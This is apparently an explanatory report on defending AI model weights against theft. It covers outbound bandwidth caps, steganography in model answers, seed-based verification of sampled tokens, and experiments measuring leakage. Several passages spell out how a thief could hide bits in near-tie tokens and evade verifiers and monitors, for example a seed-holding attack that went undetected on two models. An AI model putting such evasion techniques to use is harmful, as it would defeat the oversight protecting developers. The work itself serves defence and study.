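Whether ten days is long enough depends on how defenders use them. Rinberg distinguishes three speeds of theft. A fast theft finishes before anyone can intervene, as when an intruder takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each of 10,000 servers. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, so people have time to respond. A slow theft takes so long, perhaps two years, that newer models have made the stolen one unimportant by the time it finishes. Rinberg thinks a cap should turn fast theft into intermediate theft, which monitoring and incident response must then detect and stop.

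The same formula can be solved for the cap needed to make theft take a given time. For the example theft to take two years with a 5% usable share, the cap would have to be under 14 gigabytes a day, about a seventieth of the original terabyte. A small research installation could perhaps work within that limit, but a busy public service could not.

One commenter on Rinberg's post questioned whether the full-cap calculation was realistic. If OpenAI sends out a terabyte a day and a thief uses all of it, every customer request fails until the theft ends, and surely someone would notice. Rinberg agreed, but still thought the full-cap figure was useful as a hard bound because it doesn't depend on how alert the staff are. People who expect a thief to get only a tenth of the capacity can multiply the time by ten.

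The same commenter added that how much a thief can take undetected depends partly on spare capacity. A cap has to be higher than average traffic, or it would block customers at busy times. Suppose the cap is 1 terabyte a day and customers use 0.4. A thief can use the other 0.6 and move the example's half terabyte in 20 hours without causing any customer requests to fail. Customers would therefore have no failures to report, so detecting the theft depends on someone monitoring traffic volume on equipment the intruder cannot alter. Staff must also cut the link before the transfer finishes, which would take half a day if the thief used the whole cap.

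Staff would probably notice a sustained theft at full capacity, so a theft that stays within the spare capacity is more worrying. This is a reason to set the cap close to real traffic, which leaves less capacity spare. Text compresses well, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) examines how much compressing the answers could tighten the cap.

### Enforcing the cap

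An intruder can change the rate-limit settings in ordinary switches, such as the profiles that Extreme Networks' *Egress ACL Rate Limiting* describes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a monitor that ran entirely in software on the machines it watched, and they describe it as trivial to fool.

Greenblatt would enforce the cap physically, by giving the data centre only a few outgoing cables that cannot carry data quickly. Optical splitters would copy the light in each fibre to several separate monitoring systems, some made by unusual manufacturing processes in case the standard parts contain a backdoor. The monitors would have no internet connection and would show their totals on an attached screen for staff to read.

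A monitor on a splitter can only raise an alarm, and it may miss short bursts. The one that Sarbakysh and Moskvin built took a reading every 15 seconds. A limiter that the data has to pass through caps the rate even when nobody is watching. For parties that distrust each other, Lucid Computing suggests putting two limiters from different makers in series. The slower one then sets the speed, so a thief has to defeat both.

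A fixed-speed link is the simplest limiter, but it handles busy periods badly. The usual alternative is a token bucket, which adds to an allowance at a steady rate up to some maximum and subtracts from it whenever data leaves. A bucket that refills at 1 terabyte a day and holds at most 100 gigabytes allows short bursts, but never more than 1.1 terabytes in any 24 hours. Rinberg thinks such a device needs fewer than 200 lines of code.

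Those lines and the hardware around them still have to be right. The device has to count every byte, including the addressing information attached to each message. It needs its own clock, since a false time would renew the allowance early. It must also keep its count through a power cut, or an intruder who can restart it gets a fresh allowance each time. The timing of messages can also carry information that the byte count misses. Greenblatt thought this leak could be kept negligible, but perhaps only if the computers operating the cable remain uncompromised.

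The draft SL5 standard includes the cap in control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", which it adapts to AI from the US government's general catalogue of security controls. Thiergart and colleagues call for a physical limit on data leaving each weight enclave, low enough to make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales". They also call for monitoring, traffic analysis and checks for hidden data, but the physical limit is meant to hold even if all of these fail. The original control also requires regular exfiltration tests. The draft gives no figure for the cap and lists the right threshold as an open question.

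SC-7(10) is conditional on the model being substantially larger than the outputs crossing the boundary. It is doubtful that a large public service meets this condition, since the commenter who worked through the traffic figures estimated 1 to 10 terabytes of output per data centre per day, and the same range for the size of a model. Thiergart and colleagues instead consider an isolated network with no public service, where the model mainly does research for its developer. The condition is easier to meet there, and they suggest ways to reduce the output further, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before answers leave the enclave. The model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would carry out.

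The condition fails for small add-ons to a model. A LoRA, a set of extra weights that adapts a model to one customer's needs, may take up only 10 to 200 megabytes. Rinberg estimated that an attacker limited to a small team's ordinary traffic, about 0.7 gigabytes a day, could steal one in 20 minutes to 8 hours.

### What a cap costs

A thief can use every gigabyte of the spare capacity that a developer provides for busy periods. But without it, the developer has to make customers wait at peak times.

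Images and speech require more outgoing data than text, as the table above shows. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic between two machines with two accelerators each. Image generation reached about 700 kilobytes a second at one request every two seconds, and text produced far less. Short video clips produced less traffic than images because each clip took so long to compute. The seven-minute theft in the table is consistent with this because it assumes that millions of people watch half an hour of video a day and that the developer has bought enough machines to generate it. Brown and colleagues suggest putting the systems that generate speech and images elsewhere, so that the language model's servers send out only text. This works if those systems are separate models whose theft would matter less.

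The cap slows legitimate copying of the model as well as theft. At 1 terabyte a day, sending the 2-terabyte model from a training site to a serving site takes two days. A snapshot saved during training is larger because it includes the optimizer's running records, and Lucid Computing's figures of 8 to 16 bytes per weight imply 8 to 16 terabytes for a trillion weights. Sending an off-site backup over the network would then take 8 to 16 days, so in practice it would travel on encrypted disks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin could allow occasional bursts above the limit for loading models because their aim is to detect secret training, but a developer guarding weights cannot, because a thief could use a single burst to steal the model.

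The cap hinders training across several sites most. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, the machines would have to exchange about 1.3 terabytes of updates at every training step, or roughly every ten seconds. Under the example cap, one exchange would take 32 hours. A method called DiLoCo lets each site train alone and combine results less often, for instance every 500 steps. But 500 steps take only about an hour and a half, so the exchange would still take far longer than the training unless the developer also compressed the updates. Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network links between enclaves anyway, and mention carrying updates between sites on disks once a day as a speculative alternative. They accept that training across sites may be infeasible.

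Capping outgoing data also makes research somewhat less convenient. Lucid Computing expects that confining machines to answering requests would be fairly easy for ordinary text services but would disrupt interactive debugging, installing software as needed, and fine-tuning. Greenblatt proposed giving researchers a second data centre next to the first, with a looser cap on data moving between the two and a strict one on data leaving the site. Much of the researchers' data would then never need to leave.

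*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends a less burdensome addition: letting a message out only if it answers an incoming request. An intruder would then need outside accounts to keep sending requests, and the developer could look for those accounts. Developers have begun to accept some of these burdens. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* reported preliminary limits on outgoing data.

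Even a perfect cap does not stop an intruder from using the model where it is. Greenblatt noted that someone who controls the servers could run the model on their own tasks without monitoring, and the answers would easily fit under any cap that customers would accept. He thought this was probably considerably less bad than losing the weights, but could still cause huge problems.

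## Proofs that limit how much can be hidden in a model's answers

Even under a cap, a service has to send out answers, and an intruder who controls an inference server can choose every word of them. A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000, so an intruder who translates pieces of the weights directly into tokens can send up to 17.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 200,000) with each one. The answers would be gibberish, so a filter that flags improbable text would catch them.

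Steganography, which means hiding a message inside data that looks ordinary, is much harder to catch. Suppose a model should continue "The cat sat on the" with "mat" 60% of the time, "rug" 30% and "sofa" 10%. The intruder can send "mat" for a 0 and "rug" for a 1, and a partner outside can read the bit from a normal sentence. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved in 2002 that if standard cryptography works at all, then for any practical test of the text there is a hiding scheme whose output the test flags hardly more often than honest text. The scheme may be slow, but it can carry almost one bit for each bit of randomness in honest answers. The defender therefore has to remove the randomness, because a better text filter will not solve the problem.

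*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg et al., November 2025, revised March 2026) limits what an answer can hide by using the sampling seed, the number that fixes the random choices a model makes when it picks each token. Although an answer looks random to a customer, once the model, prompt and seed are fixed, an honest server can nearly always send only one token at each position. A trusted machine called the verifier, which has the same seed, can recompute that token and compare it with the one sent. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) used the same method to check whether companies were really running the models they advertised. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three alternatives.

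The verifier runs the prompt and the server's finished answer through the model in a single pass. This gives the model's probabilities at every position, based on the tokens the server sent, and is three to ten times faster than generating the text. If the verifier generated its own answer, one different token would change the context, and the rest of the text would diverge from the server's.

### From a seed to a token

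Inverse transform sampling lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1. In the example, "mat" takes the stretch from 0 to 0.6, "rug" from 0.6 to 0.9 and "sofa" from 0.9 to 1. The seed produces a number u between 0 and 1 for each position, and the server sends the token whose stretch contains u. If u is 0.72, the server sends "rug". Any other machine with the same seed and probabilities will pick the same token.

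The other common method, Gumbel-max, gives each token the same chance of being chosen as the first method does, but is faster on accelerators. The server uses the seed to generate a separate random number g for every token, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It adds g to the natural logarithm of the token's probability and sends the token with the highest total.

| Token | Probability | Logarithm | g | Total |
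|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.19 | −0.70 |
| rug | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1.03 | −0.17 |
| sofa | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.37 | −1.93 |

Here "rug" wins by 0.53, although "mat" was twice as likely beforehand.

### Why honest machines sometimes disagree

Both methods would be exactly repeatable if the model computed the same probabilities every time. But computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. An accelerator adds up long lists of numbers to compute each probability, and the order often depends on how many requests it is handling at once. Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the same prompt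 about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were identical every time, after which 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Rounding usually doesn't change which token is sent. If u is 0.72, moving the boundary between "mat" and "rug" by a thousandth still gives "rug". But if u is 0.6004, a machine that puts the boundary at 0.6000 sends "rug" and one that puts it at 0.6005 sends "mat". Rounding can also change the token in Gumbel-max when the two highest totals nearly tie. At these positions, an intruder can pick whichever token encodes the hidden message, because an honest server might have sent either.

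Developers can remove much of this variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the accelerator's programs to add numbers in the same order regardless of load, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the time for a batch of requests from 26 seconds to 42. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its own version adds negligible overhead when generating tokens. The widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang now have related modes, according to *Vosti* (2026).

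If an uncompromised server and the verifier always computed identical results, the verifier could require an exact match, leaving no room in the tokens for a hidden message. But the verifier would then need the same kind of chip and the same software as the server, and would share the server's flaws. A verifier built differently is harder to take over, but it has to tolerate small differences between its results and the server's.

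### The security game

To prove anything about hidden messages, Rinberg and colleagues first define theft as a game:

1. The attacker has an inside half, on the server, and an outside half. They can agree on any plan in advance, and both know the model's probabilities for the chosen prompt.
2. The game picks a random string X of n bits, which stands in for the weights, and a random seed s.
3. The inside half receives X and s and writes an answer of up to ℓ tokens.
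4. The verifier receives s and the answer. If it flags the answer, the attacker loses.
5. The outside half receives the answer and, in one version of the game, the seed as well. The attacker wins only by recovering all n bits of X exactly.

A blind guess wins with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A verifier is (α, ε)-secure if it flags honest answers with probability at most α for every seed, and no attacker wins with probability greater than 2⁻ⁿ + ε. The limit on α matters because a verifier could otherwise prevent every theft by flagging every answer, which would leave customers with no answers.

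It is reasonable to assume that the outside half knows the model's probabilities, because a thief who has already stolen a small model could hide pieces of a larger one in the small model's answers.

### The likelihood score

The verifier gives each token a score, the fixed-seed sampling likelihood:

**L(t | s) = the probability that an honest server with seed s sends token t**

The only randomness here is the rounding. The verifier flags a token if L(t | s) is below a threshold τ, which the security team sets using honest traffic.

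Running the model thousands of times to measure L for every token would take far too much computation, so Rinberg and colleagues estimate L. For inverse transform sampling, they replace u with a narrow bell curve centred on u and measure how much of the curve falls in the token's stretch. If u is 0.605 and the curve has a standard deviation of 0.01, "rug" scores 0.69, "mat" scores 0.31 and "sofa" scores almost 0. With a threshold of 0.01, the verifier accepts either "rug" or "mat", so the intruder can send one bit. If u is 0.72, only "rug" passes and the intruder can send nothing. In general, a position where the verifier accepts k tokens carries at most log₂ k bits. For Gumbel-max, the score estimates the chance that small errors in the totals would raise the token's total above the winner's.

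### A bound that holds even if the thief has the seed

Theorem 5.1 covers the version of the game in which both halves of the attacker have the seed. It uses τ in a different sense, as the most surprise the verifier will tolerate, in bits per token averaged over the whole answer. The verifier flags any answer that an honest server would produce with probability below 2^(−ℓτ). Since probabilities add up to 1, at most 2^(ℓτ) answers can pass, and the attacker can send only as many different messages as there are answers that pass. This gives

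**ε ≤ (2^(ℓτ) − 1) / 2ⁿ**

For example, if τ is 0.1, a 500-token answer has room for 50 hidden bits. An attacker who tried to send 70 bits would succeed at most about once in a million attempts. Rinberg and colleagues expect that a skilled attacker could get close to the limit.

The theorem's guarantee about false alarms is much less useful. With V as the size of the vocabulary, it is

**α = V^ℓ × 2^(−ℓτ)**

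The theorem bounds the false-alarm rate by multiplying the number of possible answers by the highest probability that any flagged answer can have. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, this bound exceeds 100% unless the threshold τ is at least 17.6 bits per token. A threshold that high would stop nothing, because a token can carry no more than that. At any practical threshold the bound is therefore uninformative, and developers have to measure the real false-alarm rate. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports mismatches on 0.4% to 1.75% of the tokens in honest answers, which is often enough that a verifier has to combine evidence from many answers.

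### Bounds for a thief without the seed

Theorems 5.2 and 5.3 apply when the outside half does not have the seed. They use a simplified verifier that, independently at each position, permits q tokens with probability p and exactly one token otherwise. Rinberg and colleagues suggest p = 0.02 and q = 2 as a rough match to their experiments. Both theorems require the seed to be longer than the answer, so that the answer is too short to leak the seed. A 500-token answer requires a seed of about 8,800 bits.

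In Theorem 5.3, the random numbers for each token depend on all the tokens before it. An intruder who wants an answer with unusually many free positions has to explore possible answers one path at a time. If the number of tries is limited, the intruder will almost never find an answer in which the share of free positions exceeds p by more than a small margin δ. Each free position carries log₂ q bits, so

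**bits per token ≤ (p + δ) × log₂ q**

With p = 0.02 and q = 2, this is about 0.02 bits per token, or ten bits in a 500-token answer. A service that sends out a terabyte of text a day, at two bytes per token, sends 500 billion tokens, which could carry 1.25 gigabytes of stolen data. Even a thief who could read every answer would need 400 days to steal the compressed half-terabyte model, compared with half a day under a cap alone.

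The figure of 0.02 is probably too low. It is roughly the share of tokens that changed when the verifier recomputed them. Free positions, where the verifier would accept a second token, must be more common, because honest machines often agree even at a near-tie. When Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the text branched at about 5% of points. They acknowledge that an attacker could look for prompts that branch more often, and that free positions may not be independent. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject, can also widen the choice, since some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough. If the true figure were 0.2, the bound would be ten times higher and the theft would take 40 days.

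Even a bound of 0.02 bits per token does not protect a 256-bit encryption key, which could leak in 12,800 tokens, or 26 answers of 500 tokens each.

### An error in the strongest bound

Theorem 5.2 restricts the intruder further. A separate trusted system supplies the random numbers for each token only after the server has committed to the previous one, so the intruder cannot explore different paths at all. The printed bound is

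**bits per token ≤ log₂ q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) × log₂(q − 1)**

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the binary entropy function, which measures the uncertainty of an event with probability x. With p = 0.02 and q = 2, h(0.98) is 0.14 and the last term is zero, so the bound is 0.86 bits per token.

This cannot be what Rinberg and colleagues intended. They call the bound very strong and describe Theorem 5.3 as slightly weaker, yet 0.86 is 43 times 0.02. The formula also gives a full bit per token when p is zero and the intruder has no choice.

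The mistake comes from Theorem B.4 in the paper's appendix, which gives the capacity of a noisy channel (the most information it can reliably carry per symbol) as log₂ q − h(e) − e × log₂(q − 1). This is the standard result when e is the probability that a symbol arrives *wrong*, with the errors spread evenly over the other symbols. But the appendix describes e as the probability that the symbol is *random*, so the proof of Theorem 5.2 sets e to 1 − p, or 0.98.

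A random symbol is sometimes right by luck, so with two options, a token that is random 98% of the time is wrong only 49% of the time. A token that was wrong 98% of the time would be very informative, because the receiver could assume the opposite. The sensible reading is therefore e = (1 − p)(q − 1)/q = 0.49. The bound then becomes 1 − h(0.49), or about 0.0003 bits per token. This is roughly 70 times stronger than Theorem 5.3, which fits what the text leads one to expect.

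Research on faulty computer memory supports the correction. *Coding Concepts and Reed-Solomon Codes* (2022) considers memory in which some cells are stuck at a fixed value. A writer who knows in advance which cells are stuck can store as many bits as there are working cells, even if the reader does not know which they are. If neither knows, the stuck cells act as random errors. When 98% of cells are stuck, the capacity is 0.02 bits per cell if the writer knows which they are, matching Theorem 5.3, and 0.0003 if neither knows, matching the corrected Theorem 5.2. Under Theorem 5.2, the intruder discovers each free position only on reaching it, so they cannot plan the message around later ones and do no better than someone who never knew.

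The corrected figure is a long-run average. It does not strictly limit the chance of success for short messages, although the theorem is stated as if it did. An attacker sending one bit in one token would succeed 51% of the time, an advantage of 0.01 over guessing, but the corrected formula allows an advantage of only 0.0001. The long-run average is the relevant measure for a theft of terabytes.

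### What the verifier has to trust

The proofs depend on assumptions about the system around the model. Most of these assumptions rely on software, though not necessarily software on the inference server.

| Assumption | What Rinberg and colleagues suggest | Reliance on software |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier runs its code honestly and does not leak the weights itself | Simple code on an isolated machine, perhaps in a trusted execution environment; several verifiers under separate teams; only the verdict leaves | Heavy: everything needed to run the model |
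| The logs hold every prompt, answer and seed, and show any tampering | A ledger of cryptographic fingerprints, signed with a key that only the logging device has | Heavy when the device records an entry; cryptography reveals later changes |
| The attacker cannot predict or influence which answers the verifier checks | Random selection inside a trusted execution environment | Moderate: selection code and chip firmware |
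| The attacker cannot choose or influence the seeds | A trusted random number generator, with the key that expands the seeds held off the server | Moderate: code on the trusted system |
| There are no side channels | Replies at a steady pace and of padded length | Depends on what controls the pace and length |
| The attacker has no physical access | Outside the scheme | Little: mainly guards, locks and cases |

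The logs are the most exposed part of Rinberg and colleagues' design. They are kept by the API server, which passes messages between customers and the inference server. Under full software compromise, the intruder controls the API server too, and can send a doctored answer while logging an honest one. Cryptographic fingerprints would then preserve a false record. The proofs therefore cover a compromised inference server, but they cover full software compromise only if the logging, the seeds and the verifier are all on equipment that the intruder cannot reach. A dedicated logging device on the only path out would be better than an ordinary server.

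The paper is inconsistent about seeds. Its main threat model lets outside attackers choose them, while Appendix E forbids this. The appendix's rule is safer, because an intruder who can keep trying new seeds could produce about a thousand correctly generated answers and send the one that happens to encode the next ten bits, and that answer would pass verification.

Keeping the seed secret is also difficult. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues do not assume that it stays secret once an intruder controls the whole server, and say that hiding it would require something like an isolated sampler. If one short key generates all the seeds, the intruder needs to leak that key only once. For Theorem 5.3, Rinberg and colleagues suggest limiting the intruder's search by requiring the server to produce tokens at a minimum speed. This may not be enough if the intruder has many accelerators and can explore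 many paths in parallel.

In the game, the verifier checks every answer. Checking a random selection instead takes less work. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, about 460 random checks give a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If the verifier checks one answer in 10,000 and an average answer is two kilobytes, the intruder can expect to send about 20 megabytes of doctored answers before one is checked. That is a very small part of a model but far more than an encryption key. An intruder who could predict the selection would hide all the data in the unchecked answers.

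The bounds also do not count information that an intruder sends through the timing of messages, and neither does a cap on bytes. Sending messages at a steady pace prevents this only if the intruder does not control the device that sets the pace.

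## Experiments in checking and compressing a model's answers

How much data a thief can hide in a model's answers depends on how often an honest server might have sent a different token, which researchers can determine only by measuring real models. The same measurements show how often a verifier would wrongly flag an honest server. Researchers have also compressed the answers so that a developer can set a tighter cap on outgoing data.

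### The verification server

The design in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* centres on a verification server, an isolated machine with a trusted copy of the model. It works as follows:

1. The API server logs every prompt, answer and sampling seed, with a note of the exact model and software version.
2. A random process that an intruder cannot predict picks a small share of the logged answers.
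3. The verification server recomputes each chosen answer in one pass.
4. It uses the seed to score every token in the logged answer.
5. If the scores look wrong across an answer, an account or a machine, the security team investigates.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest responding more strongly as evidence accumulates. Staff could slow down the accounts involved, isolate machines that keep producing odd tokens, and talk to the users, who may have an innocent explanation. A stricter design would hold back every answer until it passed the check, and generate a new one if it failed.

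Checking a token takes less accelerator time than generating it. To generate an answer, an accelerator has to go through the model again for every token, and it spends much of that time waiting for data to arrive from memory. The verifier already has the finished answer, so it can process all the positions together and keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. This explains the three- to tenfold advantage, which applies only to the answer. The server and the verifier both have to process the prompt, and this takes them about the same amount of time. If nine-tenths of all tokens are in prompts, rechecking every answer would take between a half and five-sixths as much accelerator time as serving the customers did.

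Checking a random sample of answers again keeps the amount of computation small. If a developer checks one answer in 10,000, a single accelerator could check the work of more than 10,000 others. Honest answers also contain odd tokens, so a developer will want to see many doctored answers before acting. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, 12,460 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least 100 doctored answers. A service that sends a terabyte a day in two-kilobyte answers sends 500 million answers, so checking one in 40,000 would provide that many checks within a day.

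### Leakage in four open models

Rinberg and colleagues tested the scheme on two Llama models and two Qwen models with between 3 and 30 billion weights. Each model answered 500 prompts from a public collection of real chats, writing up to 500 tokens per answer. The researchers counted how many tokens the verifier would have accepted at each position of these honest answers. They did not stage an attack, but assumed that a thief could make full use of every choice. This assumption overstates what a thief could do with those answers.

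The likelihood score did not work well alone, because about 0.1% of the tokens that Qwen3-30B had sampled correctly got the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues added a second test based on how highly the model ranks the token before the seed is used. A token with a good score is "safe". One with a bad score is "suspicious" if it is among the model's top eight or so, and "dangerous" if it ranks lower. A suspicious token can carry only about three bits, because the thief has only about eight tokens to choose from.

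With settings that marked fewer than 0.5% of honest tokens as suspicious, each Qwen3-30B token could leak less than 0.5% of the roughly 16 bits it could carry if the thief were free to send any token in the vocabulary. That is about 0.08 bits per token, four times the 0.02 that Rinberg and colleagues used to illustrate their theorems. A thief who could read a terabyte of answers a day would get 5 gigabytes of stolen data a day. A one-terabyte model would take 200 days to steal, compared with one day if the thief could fill the answers with raw weights, which is the basis for the claimed 200-fold slowdown. The half-terabyte compressed model from the earlier example would take 100 days.

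The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate of 10⁻², or one token in 100, but its introduction gives 10⁻² per cent, or one in 10,000. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because the graphs of the results plot the rate in per cent. It also fits a later experiment in which Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues applied the same rule to honest answers from Llama-3.2-3B and raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. Of 1,000 random streams of 250 answers each, 1.6% passed without an alarm, which implies about four alarms in a typical stream of 52,000 tokens, or one in 13,000. At a rate of one in 100, a typical stream would have had over 500 alarms, and no stream would have passed.

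Even a rate of one in 10,000 is high for a busy service, because about one in 20 honest 500-token answers would contain a token classed as dangerous. The estimate is also based on few false alarms, about 25 per model at most, because each model produced no more than 250,000 tokens. The rate excludes tokens classed as suspicious, and an honest answer could contain two or three of those.

Results got only slightly worse with longer prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens. Whether the model runs in a laboratory or on a public service may matter more. When Rinberg and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines with a fixed seed, the text branched at 0.2% of points, compared with about 5% for OpenAI's hosted 4o-mini. Much of this noise seems to come from varying load and from spreading the work across many machines, and a developer's verifier would have to tolerate it.

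### Trying to get past the verifier

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built two working attacks and tested them on four models. In the first attack, the thief does not have the seed and so cannot tell which token it would produce. This thief hides data by choosing among tokens to which the model assigns similar probabilities. In the second, the thief has the seed and can work out the honest token and the runner-up at each position. Where the two nearly tie, the thief sends the honest token to encode a 0 and the runner-up to encode a 1. At every other position, the thief sends the honest token.

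Raising an alarm at the first dangerous token flagged between 98% and 100% of honest streams and none of the streams from the thief without the seed. This thief sends only tokens that the model ranks highly, which count as suspicious but never as dangerous. An honest server sometimes sends a low-ranked token because the seed selects it, and if rounding makes the verifier compute a different token, the honest one counts as dangerous.

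On Qwen3-30B this thief could send about 0.12 bits per token, more than the 0.08 that the verifier was supposed to allow. The lower limit assumes that suspicious tokens stay as rare as they are in honest answers, so a developer has to notice when they become more common. If only dangerous tokens raise an alarm, a thief could in principle make every token suspicious and send up to three bits with each. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left the alarm policy to the developer, so this is a failure of one simple policy rather than of the scoring.

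Counting the answers that contain any mismatch does not work well either, because 41% to 87% of honest answers contain at least one. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues looked instead at how wide the mismatches are, because a mismatch where the honest token should have won easily is better evidence of tampering than one at a near-tie. Their monitor first estimates from trusted traffic how often honest answers contain mismatches wider than each of seven margins. It then keeps an evidence score for each margin that starts at 1. An answer with a mismatch wider than the margin can multiply the score by more than 1, and an answer without one can multiply it by less than 1. The factor depends on how far earlier answers exceeded the honest rate. The monitor raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. If the traffic stays like the trusted sample, the chance of a false alarm is at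 most 1% however long the monitor runs.

The table gives the results for streams of 250 answers. For the thief with the seed, it shows the fastest rate tested.

| Model | Bits per token without the seed | Typical answers before alarm | Bits per token with the seed | Streams caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.10 | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18 | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.16 | 10 | 0.046 | 2% |
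| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.12 | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught every stream from the thief without the seed and flagged no honest ones. It almost entirely missed the thief with the seed on the last two models. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Their honest answers had three to four times as many mismatched tokens, including more wide ones, which made the thief harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

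At 0.03 bits per token, the 250 undetected answers from Qwen3-30B would carry about 2,100 bits, enough for eight encryption keys. The monitor might do better with more calibration, since its estimates of the honest rates came from only 125 answers and needed a wide margin of error. The developer must also know that the server is clean during calibration, because otherwise the monitor's baseline could include an intruder's theft.

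### Catching bugs and substituted models

Developers also have an ordinary reason to build much of this machinery, which is to catch bugs in their serving software. A bug at Anthropic kept the model's most likely tokens from being chosen, and nobody found it for weeks, even though some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether recomputing answers would catch such faults. Their score, Token-DiFR, is the amount by which the honest token's Gumbel total exceeds that of the token sent. In the earlier example, "rug" won by 0.53, so a server that sent "mat" would score 0.53. The verifier caps very large scores and then averages the scores over many tokens.

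The tests of Token-DiFR used about a million tokens from each of nine set-ups of three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Some set-ups were honest but used different chips or software, and others had a deliberate fault. When a server secretly ran a version of the model compressed to four bits per weight, Token-DiFR separated it almost perfectly from honest servers within 300 tokens. Detecting a server that compressed only the model's working memory, to eight bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

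In one of the faults, the server ignored the probabilities in 1% of positions and picked at random between the model's two most likely tokens. A thief who hid one bit in 1% of tokens, without looking for near-ties, would produce much the same pattern. Token-DiFR detected this fault on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-30B, the average score could not separate the fault from honest variation when the servers used a mixture of chips. Giving more weight to rare large gaps fixed this. Detection also worked when the server and verifier had the same chips and software.

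Karvonen and colleagues also compared the model's internal calculations, using a short fingerprint that the server sends for each token. This detected the four-bit model from two tokens. But on its own it doesn't protect against hidden messages, because an intruder can write any text, run it through the real model and send the correct fingerprints.

### Proofs in place of recomputation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a machine confirm that a computation was correct without repeating it or seeing its secret inputs. The checking machine would then need only a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, not the weights themselves, which would remove one of the verifier's main weaknesses. The proof would also have to cover the choice of each token from the seed to prevent hidden messages. It would have to stay inside the boundary because it would contain random numbers in which a thief could hide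 data.

These proofs are slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system, zkTorch, that took 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to prove one token from a 7-billion-weight Llama model. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed 986 seconds to commit to a 13-billion-weight model and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. Repeating both steps for every token of a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days for the commitments and 18 for the proofs. Those estimates are probably too high, since the weights don't change between tokens and a prover could perhaps cover a finished answer in one pass, as the verifier does. Proof systems such as DeepProve have also become faster in 2026. But even 803 seconds per answer is thousands of times slower than running the model again, so proofs would suit occasional checks better than routine ones.

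### Compressing the answers

Besides verifying answers to reduce the share of outgoing data that a thief can use, a defender can compress them so that less data has to go out. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg and colleagues used a small open model, Mistral-7B, to predict each token of an answer. Arithmetic coding then uses fewer bits for likely tokens than for unlikely ones. A token with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so "mat" at 60% would take 0.7 bits and "sofa" at 10% would take 3.3. Anyone with the same small model can recover the exact text from the compressed data.

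On real chat logs, this method shrank the answers to 18% of their original size. Rinberg and colleagues then sorted the chats by topic and trained a small add-on to the model for each of ten topics, such as code or role play. The answers shrank to 9% with the right add-on, and to 10% when an automatic system chose the add-on from the prompt alone. The common compression program gzip shrank them to 77%. All these percentages count the original size as about 15 bits per token, the space needed to store a token's number in Mistral's vocabulary. The same text takes up roughly twice as much space in an ordinary text file, so the saving compared with a text file is larger.

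Compressed to 9% of its original size, a terabyte of daily answers takes up about 90 gigabytes. If the developer lowers the cap to match, a thief who uses the whole cap needs between five and six days to steal the half terabyte, instead of half a day.

The 200-fold slowdown from verification is relative to a thief who can send gibberish. A thief who has to write normal text can hide no more bits than the text has randomness, which the compression results suggest is about 1.35 bits per token for the chat logs (9% of 15 bits). If Qwen's answers are about as predictable as those logs, verification slows such a thief by a factor of at most about 17.

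Answers can be compressed further if their exact wording doesn't have to be preserved. Rinberg and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus solve competition maths problems and then rewrite its solutions as briefly as possible. The original solutions compressed to 7.3% of their size. The rewritten ones compressed to 3.9% of the original size, or 3.4% when the researchers picked the most compressible of ten. The rewritten text was about a quarter as long but harder to predict, so the compressed size fell by only about half. Accuracy stayed within a few percentage points, but the researchers did not measure whether the shorter versions were as clear or as useful for learning.

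### Ten yes-or-no answers

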